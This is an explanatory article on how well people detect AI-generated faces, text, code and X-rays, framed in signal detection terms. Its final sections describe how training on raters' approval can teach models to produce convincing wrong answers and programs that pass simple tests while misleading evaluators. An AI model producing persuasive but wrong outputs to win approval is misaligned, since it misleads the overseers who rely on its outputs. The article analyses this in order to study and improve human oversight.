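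Super-recognisers stood out because they were more sensitive to the unusual symmetry and averageness of AI faces. *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* (Dolan, 2026) describes this process as subconscious, so a super-recogniser might be right about a face without being able to explain why.

In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Katie Gray and colleagues tested people on faces from StyleGAN3, a newer generator than most earlier research used. Without training, super-recognisers had an average d′ of 0.02, which is no better than guessing. Other people averaged about −0.5, which means they judged AI faces to be real more often than they did real faces. Researchers call this *AI hyperrealism*, and the super-recognisers didn't show it.

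A test of one skill may also be a poor predictor of another. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* reports that people who are good at spotting AI faces aren't necessarily good at spotting AI voices. In *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, people's accuracy at telling human faces from AI-generated ones was mostly unrelated to their performance on the study's other face tasks. Dunn suspects that some people have a separate talent for spotting AI faces. To confirm this, researchers would need to show that the same people keep doing well on new sets of faces.

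### Training people to spot AI faces

Early attempts to train people by showing them typical artefacts had mixed results. Gray and colleagues describe one study in which advice and feedback raised accuracy by about 10%. In another, three kinds of training produced accuracy of around 60%, compared with 51% without training, but the differences were not statistically significant.

Gray's own training takes about five minutes. It shows people AI-generated faces with flaws and points them out, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or hair that meets the face oddly. People then judge ten faces, with feedback after each one, and look at the examples again. The main test uses new faces:

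| Group | Hits | False alarms (approximate) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-recognisers, untrained | 41% | 37% | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 64% | 37% | 0.74 | −0.02 |
| Other people, untrained | 31% | 46% | −0.49 | 0.34 |
| Other people, trained | 51% | 50% | −0.07 | 0.00 |

The false-alarm rates are estimates from each group's average d′ and c. Training made both groups more willing to call a face AI-generated, as the fall in c shows. But hits rose by at least 20 percentage points while false alarms barely changed, so both groups also got better at telling AI-generated faces from real ones.

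Even so, training only brought ordinary people from worse than guessing to about as good as guessing. The gains were also smaller when people had to pick the AI face from a pair, where being more suspicious can't help. Super-recognisers scored 54% without training and 64% with it, while other people scored 42% and 48%.

Gray compared separate groups of trained and untrained people, so the trained groups might have been more talented to begin with. But the trained super-recognisers had scored slightly lower on some of the earlier face tests, so greater talent probably doesn't explain their better results. Training also made people slower. Ordinary participants averaged 3.0 seconds per face with training and 1.6 seconds without it, so part of the improvement may have come from looking for longer.

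#### Training people's overall impressions

Training people to look for artefacts is little use when a face has no visible ones. Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, instead had people pay attention to their overall impression of a face. Rambler's *Психологи научили людей идеально отличать настоящие лица от нарисованных ИИ*, a Russian news report, lists six qualities: how distinctive, memorable, well proportioned, symmetrical, attractive and expressive a face is. Participants got no instructions on how to use these qualities and worked it out by making judgements and then seeing the right answers.

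All 45 participants improved on faces they hadn't seen in training. Average accuracy rose from 41.4% to 81.1%, according to Rambler, and the best participants were almost perfect. 24tv.ua's *Ученые нашли способ научить людей распознавать сгенерированные лица лучше, чем алгоритмы* explains that participants had to pick the AI face from a set with two real ones. Guessing would give 33%. If both of Rambler's figures come from this task, d′ rose from about 0.3 to about 1.7. As with pairs, participants couldn't have produced that gain just by becoming more suspicious.

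This is a much larger improvement than Gray's, but it took far more practice. Participants completed 576 trials, compared with ten practice faces in Gray's study. A separate group that took the test twice without training showed that familiarity with the test didn't explain the gains. Researchers in Canada also repeated the training online. The University of Victoria's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud* reports that the new participants improved just as much and also became faster, so they weren't doing better simply by looking for longer.

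### Learning from feedback on text

Milička and colleagues tested whether feedback alone could teach people to recognise AI text. They had GPT-4o continue passages from a collection of Czech writing. Participants saw each continuation beside the original author's and chose the human one. Half of them found out after each pair whether they were right, while the others found out only at the end.

The group with feedback got 65.1% of its answers right (a d′ of about 0.55), compared with 55.4% (about 0.19) for the group without. Extra suspicion can't explain this difference either. The odds of a right answer also rose by about 5% per pair during the test for people with feedback, while people without it didn't improve.

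Feedback seems to have worked partly by correcting false beliefs. Participants without it tended to assume that the text they found easier to read was human. Their odds of choosing correctly were about eight times higher when this was true than when it wasn't, compared with about three times higher for participants who got feedback. A few people in the group without feedback were wrong on most pairs, probably because they stuck to a bad rule.

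The gain is real but modest, especially for someone judging texts one at a time, where a d′ of 0.55 would give only about 61% accuracy. Participants had scored just 17 pairs, though, and the 576 trials in Dawel's study suggest that more practice might have helped. But Milička and colleagues cite an earlier study in which immediate feedback didn't improve people's performance. They also note that of the three kinds of short training that Clark and colleagues tried on GPT-3's text, only training with examples produced a significant improvement.

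### Whether the gains last and transfer

The best evidence that the effects of training last comes from the DISCERN-AI programme. University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) describes tests with over 600 people, including a surprise test 20 days after training. Part of the programme teaches people to ignore unreliable cues, such as smooth skin and smiling. Training raised participants' accuracy at detecting AI faces from below chance to above chance, with more hits and fewer false alarms. Gray and colleagues, who cite an earlier version of this research, say the effect lasted at least 20 days.

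Dawel and her colleagues have not yet done a follow-up test of their training. They are still working on making the gains last, according to the University of Aberdeen's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud*. The Czech study ended after a single session.

There is less evidence that training works on newer generators, and research on passport fraud gives some reason to doubt that it does. Fraudsters can blend two people's faces into one photograph that both can use. Gray and colleagues describe a study in which people learned to spot these blends from traces such as blurred hair. In a later study, the researchers removed the obvious traces and taught subtler signs such as smooth skin, and the training had no effect. As generators improve, training people to look for artefacts in AI faces could fail in the same way.

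Dawel and colleagues argue that overall impressions may remain useful for longer because they reflect a systematic bias in how generators work. But they tested their training on StyleGAN faces, and other systems may not have the same bias. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, which used faces from a diffusion model, participants rated the real faces as less distinctive than the synthetic ones. Someone who had learned from StyleGAN faces that a forgettable face is probably AI-generated could therefore mistake real faces for AI-generated ones.

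The generator may not fully explain this reversal, since the faces in that study were also more racially diverse than those in the research that first reported hyperrealism. Still, it suggests retesting people on a new generator before relying on what they learned from an old one. The same applies to text. Milička and colleagues used only GPT-4o, so their participants may have learned to recognise that model's habits rather than AI writing in general.

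### Confidence and accuracy

People who can't identify AI output are often confident that they can. The four people in Russell's study who didn't use AI for writing rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5 on average, not far below the frequent users' 4.39 on the same articles. In Dunn's study, people were consistently confident that they could spot AI faces, even when their scores didn't justify it.

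In the Czech study, participants without feedback were least accurate on the answers they were most confident about, getting fewer than half of them right. Participants with feedback were much more accurate on their most confident answers. So feedback made high confidence a better sign that an answer was right, but it barely changed average confidence, which was 4.3 out of 7 without feedback and 4.2 with it.

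Dawel's participants showed appropriate confidence only after training. The frequent AI users in Russell's study received no feedback on their performance, but they were still less confident on harder material. Their average confidence fell from 4.39 on the first batch to 4.21 on o1-Pro's articles. They chose the lowest confidence rating for 15% of the o1-Pro articles written to avoid detection.

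A rater's confidence is therefore a poor guide to skill unless the rater has had a chance to learn from mistakes. Milička and colleagues give the example of a teacher who is overconfident about spotting AI-written essays and accuses an innocent student. The teacher may never learn of the mistake, and so may keep using the same bad rule.

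## How expectations, labels and time limits change what raters find

The same person can find more or fewer flaws in the same material depending on what they are told about it, how many flaws they expect and how much time they have. These conditions can change where a rater looks and for how long, which changes how much evidence the rater gathers and therefore d′. They can also change how much evidence the rater requires before flagging something, which moves the criterion.

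Take the rater from the earlier example, who flags 70% of flawed items and 20% of sound ones, and suppose that a warning raises the hit rate to 80%:

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 70% | 20% | 1.37 |
| Afterwards, if the rater is only more suspicious | 80% | 30% | 1.37 |
| Afterwards, if the rater only looks more carefully | 80% | 20% | 1.68 |

Hit rates alone don't distinguish the last two rows. The difference matters in practice because extra suspicion makes raters send back more sound work, while extra care mostly takes more time.

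### Radiologists who didn't know about the fakes

Tordjman and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging*, tested 17 radiologists from six countries on 264 X-rays, half of them synthetic. The first set had 77 real X-rays and 77 that the researchers made with GPT-4o. The radiologists rated the images' quality and gave diagnoses without knowing what the study was about. The researchers then asked them, "Did you notice anything unusual about these images?" (quoted in JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot*). Seven of the 17 (41%) said that some of the images were AI-generated.

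The researchers then told the radiologists that the set contained synthetic images and asked them to classify each X-ray as real or synthetic. Their average accuracy was 75%. On a second set of 110 chest X-rays, half of them generated by a diffusion model called RoentGen, it was 70%. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

The 41% is a share of radiologists and the 75% is an average share of images, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much the warning improved detection. A radiologist who noticed a single fake among the 77 would count fully towards the 41%. One who noticed nothing and then guessed on every image would add nothing to the 41% but would still score about 50% on the second task.

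Some press reports misstate the 41% figure, which Hall (2026), in *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?*, correctly reports as seven of the 17 readers. MedBound Times' *AI-Generated X-Rays Fool Radiologists and Chatbots* gives it as the share of fake images that unwarned radiologists identified, and JUCM gives it as the share of radiologists who thought the fakes were of poor technical quality. The press release, RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), also seems to contain an error. It gives 62% to 78% as the range of individual accuracy on the RoentGen images, but the paper's abstract gives those numbers as the margin of error around the average.

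A proper before-and-after comparison would be hard to run, because asking radiologists whether an X-ray is synthetic tells them that some are. Researchers could instead ask radiologists to note anything odd as they read each X-ray, then compare their remarks on real and synthetic ones.

The warning could have worked in both ways. Before it, the radiologists were looking for disease, and JUCM reports that about 92% of their diagnoses were right for both real and synthetic images. Afterwards, they had a reason to look at features that matter less for a diagnosis. According to Hall, the telltale signs they mentioned most were overly smooth bones, uniform grain and slightly unnatural soft tissue.

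They may also have become fairly suspicious. Tordjman told the press that one in five synthetic X-rays went undetected. If that refers to the GPT-4o images, the hit rate was about 80%, and an average accuracy of 75% implies that the radiologists wrongly flagged about 30% of the real X-rays. The study can't show how much of the improvement came from looking differently and how much from suspicion, because nobody knows how many real X-rays they would have doubted before the warning.

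### Warnings about chatbots

In everyday life, people start with very little suspicion that a text is AI-written. Katie Couric Media's *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written by AI* describes research in which recipients usually didn't suspect that AI had written a message unless it was obvious. In signal detection theory, these readers would have a very high criterion for judging a text to be AI-written, and they could have one whether or not they are any good at recognising AI text.

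Kober and colleagues (2026) found that forewarned participants identified a chatbot partner 85% of the time, compared with 52% for participants who were not warned. Both figures are hit rates, so the gap could come from better detection or from greater suspicion of all partners. Suppose the participants without a warning would have mistaken 5% of human partners for chatbots. If the warning had made people more suspicious but no more skilful, the forewarned group would have mistaken about 25% of human partners for chatbots. If the forewarned group's error rate had also been 5%, the whole gain would reflect better detection.

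Even people who know from the start that they may be dealing with AI, as participants in a Turing test do, don't always detect it well. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2025), participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people to be human 67% of the time after five-minute conversations. If an answer of "AI" counts as a flag, the hit rate was 46% and the false-alarm rate was 33%, which gives a d′ of about 0.34 and a c of about 0.27. Participants could therefore tell GPT-4 from a person slightly better than chance, despite the paper's title, but they still leaned towards answering "human". They did much better against ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot, which they judged to be human only 22% of the time (a d′ of about 1.2).

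In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had each interrogator talk to a person and an AI system at the same time and then decide which was human. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, interrogators chose it over the real person 73% of the time, so they were right in only 27% of cases (a d′ of about −0.87).

Greater suspicion couldn't have helped these interrogators, because they were choosing between two partners. Someone who sees no difference is right half the time, so these interrogators, who did worse, had noticed a difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Warning people that there is something to find doesn't teach them what a chatbot sounds like, and someone who expects a machine to be stiff and formal may mistake a reserved human for one. The result also depended heavily on the system. According to UC San Diego's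 *AI can seem more human than real humans*, interrogators judged Llama 3.1, which had the same persona instructions, to be the human 56% of the time and GPT-4o only about 21% of the time.

### Labels on text

Unlike a warning that some items may be AI-generated, a label identifies which ones. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of labels in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*. They paired human-written texts with versions by ChatGPT, Claude 2 or Llama 3.1 and asked online workers which was better. The texts were introductions to Wikipedia articles, summaries of news stories, and persuasive paragraphs. Some workers saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw the labels "Human Generated" and "AI Generated" swapped.

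The paper scores each text by how many of its three raters preferred it. Dividing those scores by three gives the share of votes for the human-written text:

| Material | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia introductions | 49% | 65% | 32% |
| News summaries | 45% | 61% | 24% |
| Persuasive paragraphs | 49% | 64% | 32% |

Without labels, people slightly preferred the AI text. With labels, they preferred whichever text the label called human. A true label moved the vote by 15 or 16 percentage points, and a false one moved it by at least as much in the other direction. (The paper's headline figure of over 30% is the relative increase in the score.)

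Votes followed the labels, even false ones, so this result reflects a change in criterion, a bias towards one of the two options. If the labels had made people read more carefully, false labels should have helped the better text as much as true ones did. However, the workers were stating preferences, and the study didn't test whether a label would help them find a false statement.

Zhu and colleagues argue that the preference for text labelled as human-written is a prejudice, because they found no hallucinations in the more than 20 samples they checked from each model in the rephrasing and summarising tasks. This is convincing for the Wikipedia paragraphs, because workers had to choose the more readable text and could judge that from the text itself. It is less convincing for the persuasive paragraphs, because someone who can't check the claims in an argument might reasonably trust it less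 after learning that it came from a system known to invent facts.

The data only partly support the paper's further conclusion that raters can't tell human and AI text apart. In the test without labels, workers correctly guessed which text was human about 50% of the time for Wikipedia introductions and persuasive paragraphs, but 57% of the time for summaries. With about 1,800 guesses for each kind of text, 57% is very unlikely to be luck. The AI summaries averaged 44 words and the human ones 36, which may have been a clue.

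#### When a label makes no difference

A German experiment by Laura König and colleagues found no effect from labeling a text as AI-generated. Hedrih's *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* reports that 774 adults each read one short text about nutrition. ChatGPT had written all the texts, but only half of the participants saw a note saying so. The two groups' ratings of how trustworthy, interesting and understandable the texts were didn't differ significantly.

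Many participants hadn't taken in the note. When the researchers asked whether the text had named its source, 59% of those shown the note said it hadn't. Of the 159 people who remembered a source, 85% correctly named ChatGPT or AI, or a little over a third of everyone shown the note. A label that most people overlook can hardly change their average rating much, even if it strongly affects those who notice it. People who noticed it were somewhat less willing to share the text, but they may already have been more careful readers.

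Participants in the two experiments also had different tasks. Zhu's workers saw "Human Generated" and "AI Generated" next to each other and had to choose, which makes a label hard to ignore. König's participants rated one text, with no human-written alternative. *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content* (2025) is closer to Zhu's result, since users favour such content only "until they know it's AI", according to its full title.

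Readers who aren't told whether a person or an AI wrote a text may guess. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants read justifications for moral and other choices, guessed whether a person or a language model had written each one, and said whether they agreed with it. Their guesses were better than chance but less than 75% accurate, so they must have rated many of the justifications while mistaken about the source. Researchers who hide the source and don't ask readers what they believe about it can't tell how much those beliefs affected the ratings.

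Labels could also affect how much effort people make. Heidelberg University's *When Artificial Intelligence Creates Stronger Emotional Closeness than a Human* reports that people who knew in advance that their conversation partner was an AI put less effort into their answers than they did with human partners. That research was about closeness, and people who write shorter answers may not read less carefully. But if raters made less effort on anything labelled as AI, the label would lower their d′ while making them more suspicious.

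### Labels and warnings when there are flaws to find

A nutritional scientist had checked König's texts, which therefore had no known errors, so participants who became more suspicious had nothing to catch. To test whether warnings help people catch mistakes, researchers need both flawed and sound material.

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people questions with answers that were genuine, slightly hallucinated or badly hallucinated, and asked how accurate each answer seemed. Some participants also saw a warning that the content might be inaccurate. With or without the warning, people rated genuine answers as most accurate and badly hallucinated ones as least accurate. The warning lowered their ratings of hallucinated answers but had no significant effect on their ratings of genuine ones.

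If the warning had only made people more suspicious, their ratings of the genuine answers should have fallen too. The study detected no such fall, which suggests that the warning improved discrimination (raised d′). But the analysis could have missed a small one, and people may have been so sure of some genuine answers that a little extra suspicion didn't change their ratings.

For code, the closest test is *Developer Behaviors in Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024). Tang, Chen and colleagues had 28 programmers check and repair code by GitHub's Copilot in three software projects while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The researchers told half the programmers that an AI had written the code, and the other half often didn't realise that it had.

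The programmers who knew did better, searched more and reported a higher mental workload. This looks like the first route, in which a label changes how people inspect the code. However, they also used Copilot more, so some of their advantage may have come from its help rather than from their own reading. The study measured how well people repaired code as well as how well they checked it. It didn't count hits and false alarms on finished programs, so d′ can't be calculated for either group.

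In Khojah's study, people wrote all the code, including the code labelled as AI-generated, so any difference in how reviewers behaved must have come from the label. Reviewers spent longer on the code with the AI label, as the title *Same Scrutiny, More Time* suggests, but this isn't evidence that they found more flaws.

### When flaws are rare

Raters also form expectations from experience. If the last 200 outputs were fine, the next one probably is too, and raters who learn this check it less thoroughly and demand more evidence before flagging it. As a result, they show what psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

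The classic demonstration is *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), in which Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search cluttered pictures for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did, even though the pictures were no harder.

The effect isn't limited to volunteers in a laboratory. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists later read the same cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%. (They also knew by then that they were in an experiment, which may account for some of the improvement.)

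A follow-up by Wolfe and colleagues in 2007, *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, concluded that the effect is a change of criterion, with d′ staying about the same. The earlier worked example shows what that would mean for someone checking AI output. The rater had a d′ of 1.37 and a batch of 1,000 outputs, of which 20 were flawed. Suppose that the rarity of flaws makes this rater more reluctant to flag, so that the hit rate falls from 70% to 50%:

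| | Flaws caught (of 20) | Sound outputs flagged (of 980) | Outputs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual criterion | 14 | 196 | 79.8% |
| More reluctant | 10 | about 84 | about 90.6% |

A rater who is reluctant to report flaws is right more often overall and wastes far less of other people's time, but misses half of the flaws. An employer who looked only at accuracy would think the rater had improved. This reluctance is sensible if a false alarm wastes a minute and a missed flaw does very little harm, but not if the flaw is a security hole.

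The change of criterion may not be the whole explanation, because people also give up searching sooner when they seldom find anything, which can lower d′. This may make little difference in a single picture, but someone who stops halfway through a long report can't catch errors in the second half, however willing they are to flag them.

These experiments used pictures of objects and medical scans, so the size of the effect could be quite different when people check AI-generated text or code. A study of emails suggests that the effect also occurs when people read. In *Hacking the Human* (2018), Sawyer and Hancock had people process 300 emails, some of which were attacks. Attacks were more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the emails than when they were more common.

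Half of the X-rays shown to the radiologists in Tordjman's study were synthetic, but ten of the 17 radiologists didn't report any. They had every reason to expect none. People's beliefs about the base rate can therefore matter even when they are badly wrong, and studies differ in what they tell raters about it. Langer's team told the children in its study the true proportion, while the radiologists in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* had to decide whether each X-ray was synthetic without knowing how many were. These different instructions alone could give two groups with the same d′ different hit rates.

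Wolfe's team found it hard to talk people out of their reluctance, but short bursts of practice worked. During this practice, targets were common and searchers learned whether each answer was right. This is one reason to plant known errors in the material that raters check.

### Time limits

A deadline's main effect is to lower raters' sensitivity (d′), because it cuts short their search for evidence. The clearest figures for AI output come from Kamali's images, which were shown for random lengths of time. Visitors' accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 1.17 at one second, 1.48 at five seconds and 1.65 at twenty, so the first few seconds helped most.

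Time limits can also affect the criterion. A rater who has found nothing when time runs out still has to answer, and most people checking a document will then approve it. Deadlines should therefore produce more misses than false alarms. An editor who instead rejects whatever isn't checked in time would let fewer errors through but send back a lot of good work.

In *Fake News, Fast and Slow* (2020), Bago, Rand and Pennycook asked people to judge news headlines quickly while remembering a pattern, then let them reconsider without a time limit. After reconsidering, people believed false headlines less and true ones about as much as before. They had become better at telling true from false, since greater suspicion would have lowered belief in both. But the first judgement combined a deadline with a memory task, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the deadline. The headlines were also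 written by people, and a false headline may be easier to doubt on reflection than a chatbot's plausible mistake.

Wen's evaluators also had a time limit, as did the participants in both of the Turing tests described above, who had five minutes to talk. Everyone doing a given task had the same limit, so the results can't show how much better people would do with more time. The results are still useful as a measure of hurried checking, which is common in practice.

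More time helps only if the rater knows enough to find the error. Ten extra minutes might let a reviewer of `count_pages` think of the right test, but wouldn't help a reviewer who has never heard of the insurance convention.

Spending more time on one output also leaves less for the others. Suppose a rater has an hour to check 20 outputs, ten of which contain one flaw each. At three minutes per output, the rater checks all 20 and catches half of the flaws, missing five. At six minutes per output, the rater catches 70% of the flaws but checks only ten outputs, which contain five flaws on average, and so finds about 3.5. If the unchecked outputs are released anyway, about 6.5 flaws get through, so the faster check is better. If unchecked outputs are held until someone checks them, only about 1.5 flaws get through that hour, so the slower check is better.

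## Convincing style and training on raters' approval

A flaw that a rater misses can turn up again in later outputs if developers use the rating to train a model. Suppose a developer uses RLHF to train a chatbot that summarises company reports. Raters compare pairs of summaries and choose the one they prefer. Having people rate every output during training would be too slow and expensive, so the developer uses the raters' choices to train a *reward model*, a second AI system that scores outputs by how much people would like them. The chatbot then writes many more summaries, and training makes it more likely to produce high-scoring ones.

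Reward models usually connect scores to choices with this formula, in which r is an output's score:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose raters choose a confident summary with a wrong sales figure over a cautious, correct one 60% of the time. The reward model fits their choices best by scoring the wrong summary about 0.4 higher. Training then moves the chatbot towards similar summaries, because the score doesn't record that the figure was wrong.

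Occasional misses do limited harm. If raters catch a certain kind of error half the time, their ratings still teach the model to avoid it. The trouble comes from errors that raters almost never notice, or notice less often when the text has a certain style. Here is an invented example of two styles that a model could learn:

| Style | Answers that are right | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | All answers approved |
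|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 90% | 40% | 70% |
| More convincing | 50% | 90% | 65% | 77.5% |

The second style is right less often but wins more approval, so training on approval favours it. Nobody has to intend this.

### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides errors. They had five language models summarise news, describe products and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions told the models to sound either authoritative or unsure, and other outputs had no instruction about tone. Crowdworkers marked errors of several types, and the researchers carefully checked a subset of the outputs themselves. The figures below are for factual errors and leave out answers in which the model refused the request:

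| Tone | Crowdworkers found an error | Researchers found an error | Highest possible hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The last column, which isn't in the paper, divides the first figure by the second. This assumes that the researchers were right and the crowdworkers raised no false alarms, so the true hit rates were probably lower. Authoritative answers contained about twice as many errors as cautious ones, but crowdworkers flagged fewer than a third as many in them.

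Crowdworkers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 for checking a pair of answers for seven types of error, and their median pay of over £13 an hour implies that they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair, which left little time to look anything up.

The experiment doesn't isolate tone completely, because the instructions also changed what the models wrote. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and to contain fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers also acknowledge that their labels may have been biased. Even so, moderate labeling errors wouldn't remove the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%.

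RLHF usually relies on raters' overall preferences rather than lists of errors, and overall scores reflect factual mistakes even less than such lists do. In an earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues had one group mark ten types of error in 900 outputs while another group rated the same outputs from 1 to 5. Refusals to answer lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the source, which take more effort to find, lowered it much less.

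The crowdworkers also let their general impression of an answer affect how they judged its details. The researchers sometimes showed them an answer to a different question. They correctly called it irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in it, neither of which depends on the question. People who had first checked an answer for specific errors gave overall scores that tracked those errors more closely.

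More assertive answers also got higher quality scores (a correlation of 0.68), so training on such scores could make a model more assertive without making it more accurate. Hosking and colleagues found what they call preliminary evidence of this. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same level of rated quality, but the two models differed in many other ways.

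### Length, formality and citations

In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) looked for other features that make people accept bad answers. Three evaluators judged answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat in three rounds, and two analysts then studied their scores and comments. The evaluators tended to treat length, formal structure and the number of references as signs of quality, even when the references were unreliable or had little to do with the question.

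In one task, a traveller wanted to see Japan's cherry blossoms but could only go in mid-May. Le Chat suggested festivals that would be over by then and mentioned only at the end that most of the blossoms would be gone. Evaluators rarely complained about irrelevant material like this, and often treated extra detail as a bonus.

The last round included questions about things that don't exist, such as a UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly said there was no such charter, but then listed changes in UNESCO's approach as though they answered the question. No evaluator reported the problem.

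All five evaluators were members of the research team, and they missed errors even though they knew the purpose of the experiment. But five colleagues from one university are too few to show how common these habits are, and the study didn't measure hit rates or false alarms. The evaluators were also inconsistent, and sometimes gave poor ratings to correct answers with good references. Hosking's experiment is much stronger evidence that style affects error detection, while Oliveira's gives some idea of which features to test next.

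### What happened after RLHF

These studies show that raters miss errors in convincing text, but they don't show that training on raters' approval makes such text more common. Wen and colleagues made the first direct test of this by having people judge a model's outputs before and after RLHF. Earlier researchers had deliberately instructed or trained models to mislead, while Wen's team tested whether ordinary training would produce misleading outputs.

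The researchers used two models with 7 billion parameters each, which was small even then. One, based on Llama 2, answered questions about long passages, and the other wrote programs. They trained the question-answering model in two separate experiments. In the first, the reward model had learned from people's judgements of answers and arguments for this kind of task. In the second, it had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots.

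The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, with three minutes per item, and ten students who knew Python, with ten minutes. They judged outputs for 250 questions in each experiment without knowing whether an output came from before or after RLHF:

| Experiment | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
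| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last column shows misses, which the paper calls false positives. Wen and colleagues calculated this column only from questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the rise.

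Training changed the material being judged, whereas the warnings and deadlines in the earlier examples changed how raters behaved. Evaluators didn't know which outputs came from the trained model, so they couldn't have relaxed their criterion for those outputs. In signal detection terms, training moved the wrong outputs closer to the right ones, so the same evaluators found them harder to tell apart.

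An error rate of 58.5% is also worse than guessing between two answers. If about half of the model's answers were right, someone who approved every answer would be wrong about half the time, so readers who did worse must have approved wrong answers more often than right ones.

Evaluators made more errors after RLHF even though they put in about as much effort. Readers used nearly all of their three minutes before and after RLHF. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the experiment, so the increase didn't come from a few gullible people.

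The trained reading model's arguments for wrong answers were generally more coherent and seemed better supported. The trained programming model's wrong programs were harder to read but more likely to pass the students' simple tests. Readers also became more confident in their mistakes and more often said they were 100% sure of a wrong answer.

Rising approval can therefore be mistaken for progress. Developers often notice training failures by reading a few outputs, but Wen and colleagues point out that convincing errors could fool the developers too.

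### Deadlines and the two-test reward

The reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. Evaluators had three minutes, so they had to skim or search for the relevant part. This was hard, and they misjudged the model's answers over 40% of the time even before RLHF. Wen and colleagues took their time limits from earlier experiments and argue that the limits are realistic, because people who rate chatbots online often spend only about a minute on a judgement. Raters with an hour and a good knowledge of the subject might have been misled much less often.

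In the programming experiment, a program earned a reward if it passed the two simplest unit tests for its problem. This wasn't strictly RLHF, because the reward came from tests rather than people. Wen and colleagues used tests because they didn't have enough human judgements of programs to train a reward model, and because the students in their pilot had relied on a few simple tests.

They then checked how well the substitute matched the students' verdicts. The two-test reward correlated with a student's judgement at 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two students. Actual correctness correlated with a student's judgement at only 0.49. The reward therefore imitated fairly well how these students judged programs in ten minutes, but it may not match the judgement of an experienced reviewer who knows to try zero items and exact multiples of the page size.

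### A challenge to the reading results

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that flaws in the training setup could have caused much of the effect. They had planned to build on the experiment but found two problems in its code.

First, the reward model was given the question, the two possible answers and the trained model's response, but not the passage, so it could assess whether an argument sounded plausible but not check whether it was true. Second, the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens before giving it to the model being trained. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and it classified 86–88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. Because the model usually couldn't find the right answer and was rewarded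 for sounding right, it could learn little except how to be persuasive.

Chandna and colleagues fixed both problems, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and made several smaller changes. When they then repeated the training with the general reward, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

The researchers also ran the new setup with the two problems put back. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage was clearly important. But accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose, whereas it had fallen when they reran the original setup. The newer model or one of the other changes must also have made a difference, but they didn't have enough computing time to find out which.

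Wen's team defended the missing passage as realistic, since judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole text either. Chandna and colleagues replied that those judges had other help in judging whether an argument was true, and that the original paper never mentions the restriction. The second point is hard to dismiss, because readers of a paper about standard RLHF would assume that the reward model had access to the passage.

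Still, the rerun doesn't overturn the human results. Evaluators approved more wrong answers after the original training, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation. They argue that a model has to exploit the reward model before it can mislead people, and that it no longer did so after their fixes. But a model can become more accurate and more convincing at the same time. At 72% accuracy, the retrained model still gets 28% of answers wrong, and without new evaluators nobody knows whether those errors became harder to spot.

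They also didn't rerun the programming experiment or the one with the task-specific reward. The code for the programming experiment had a milder version of the same problem. It cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code.

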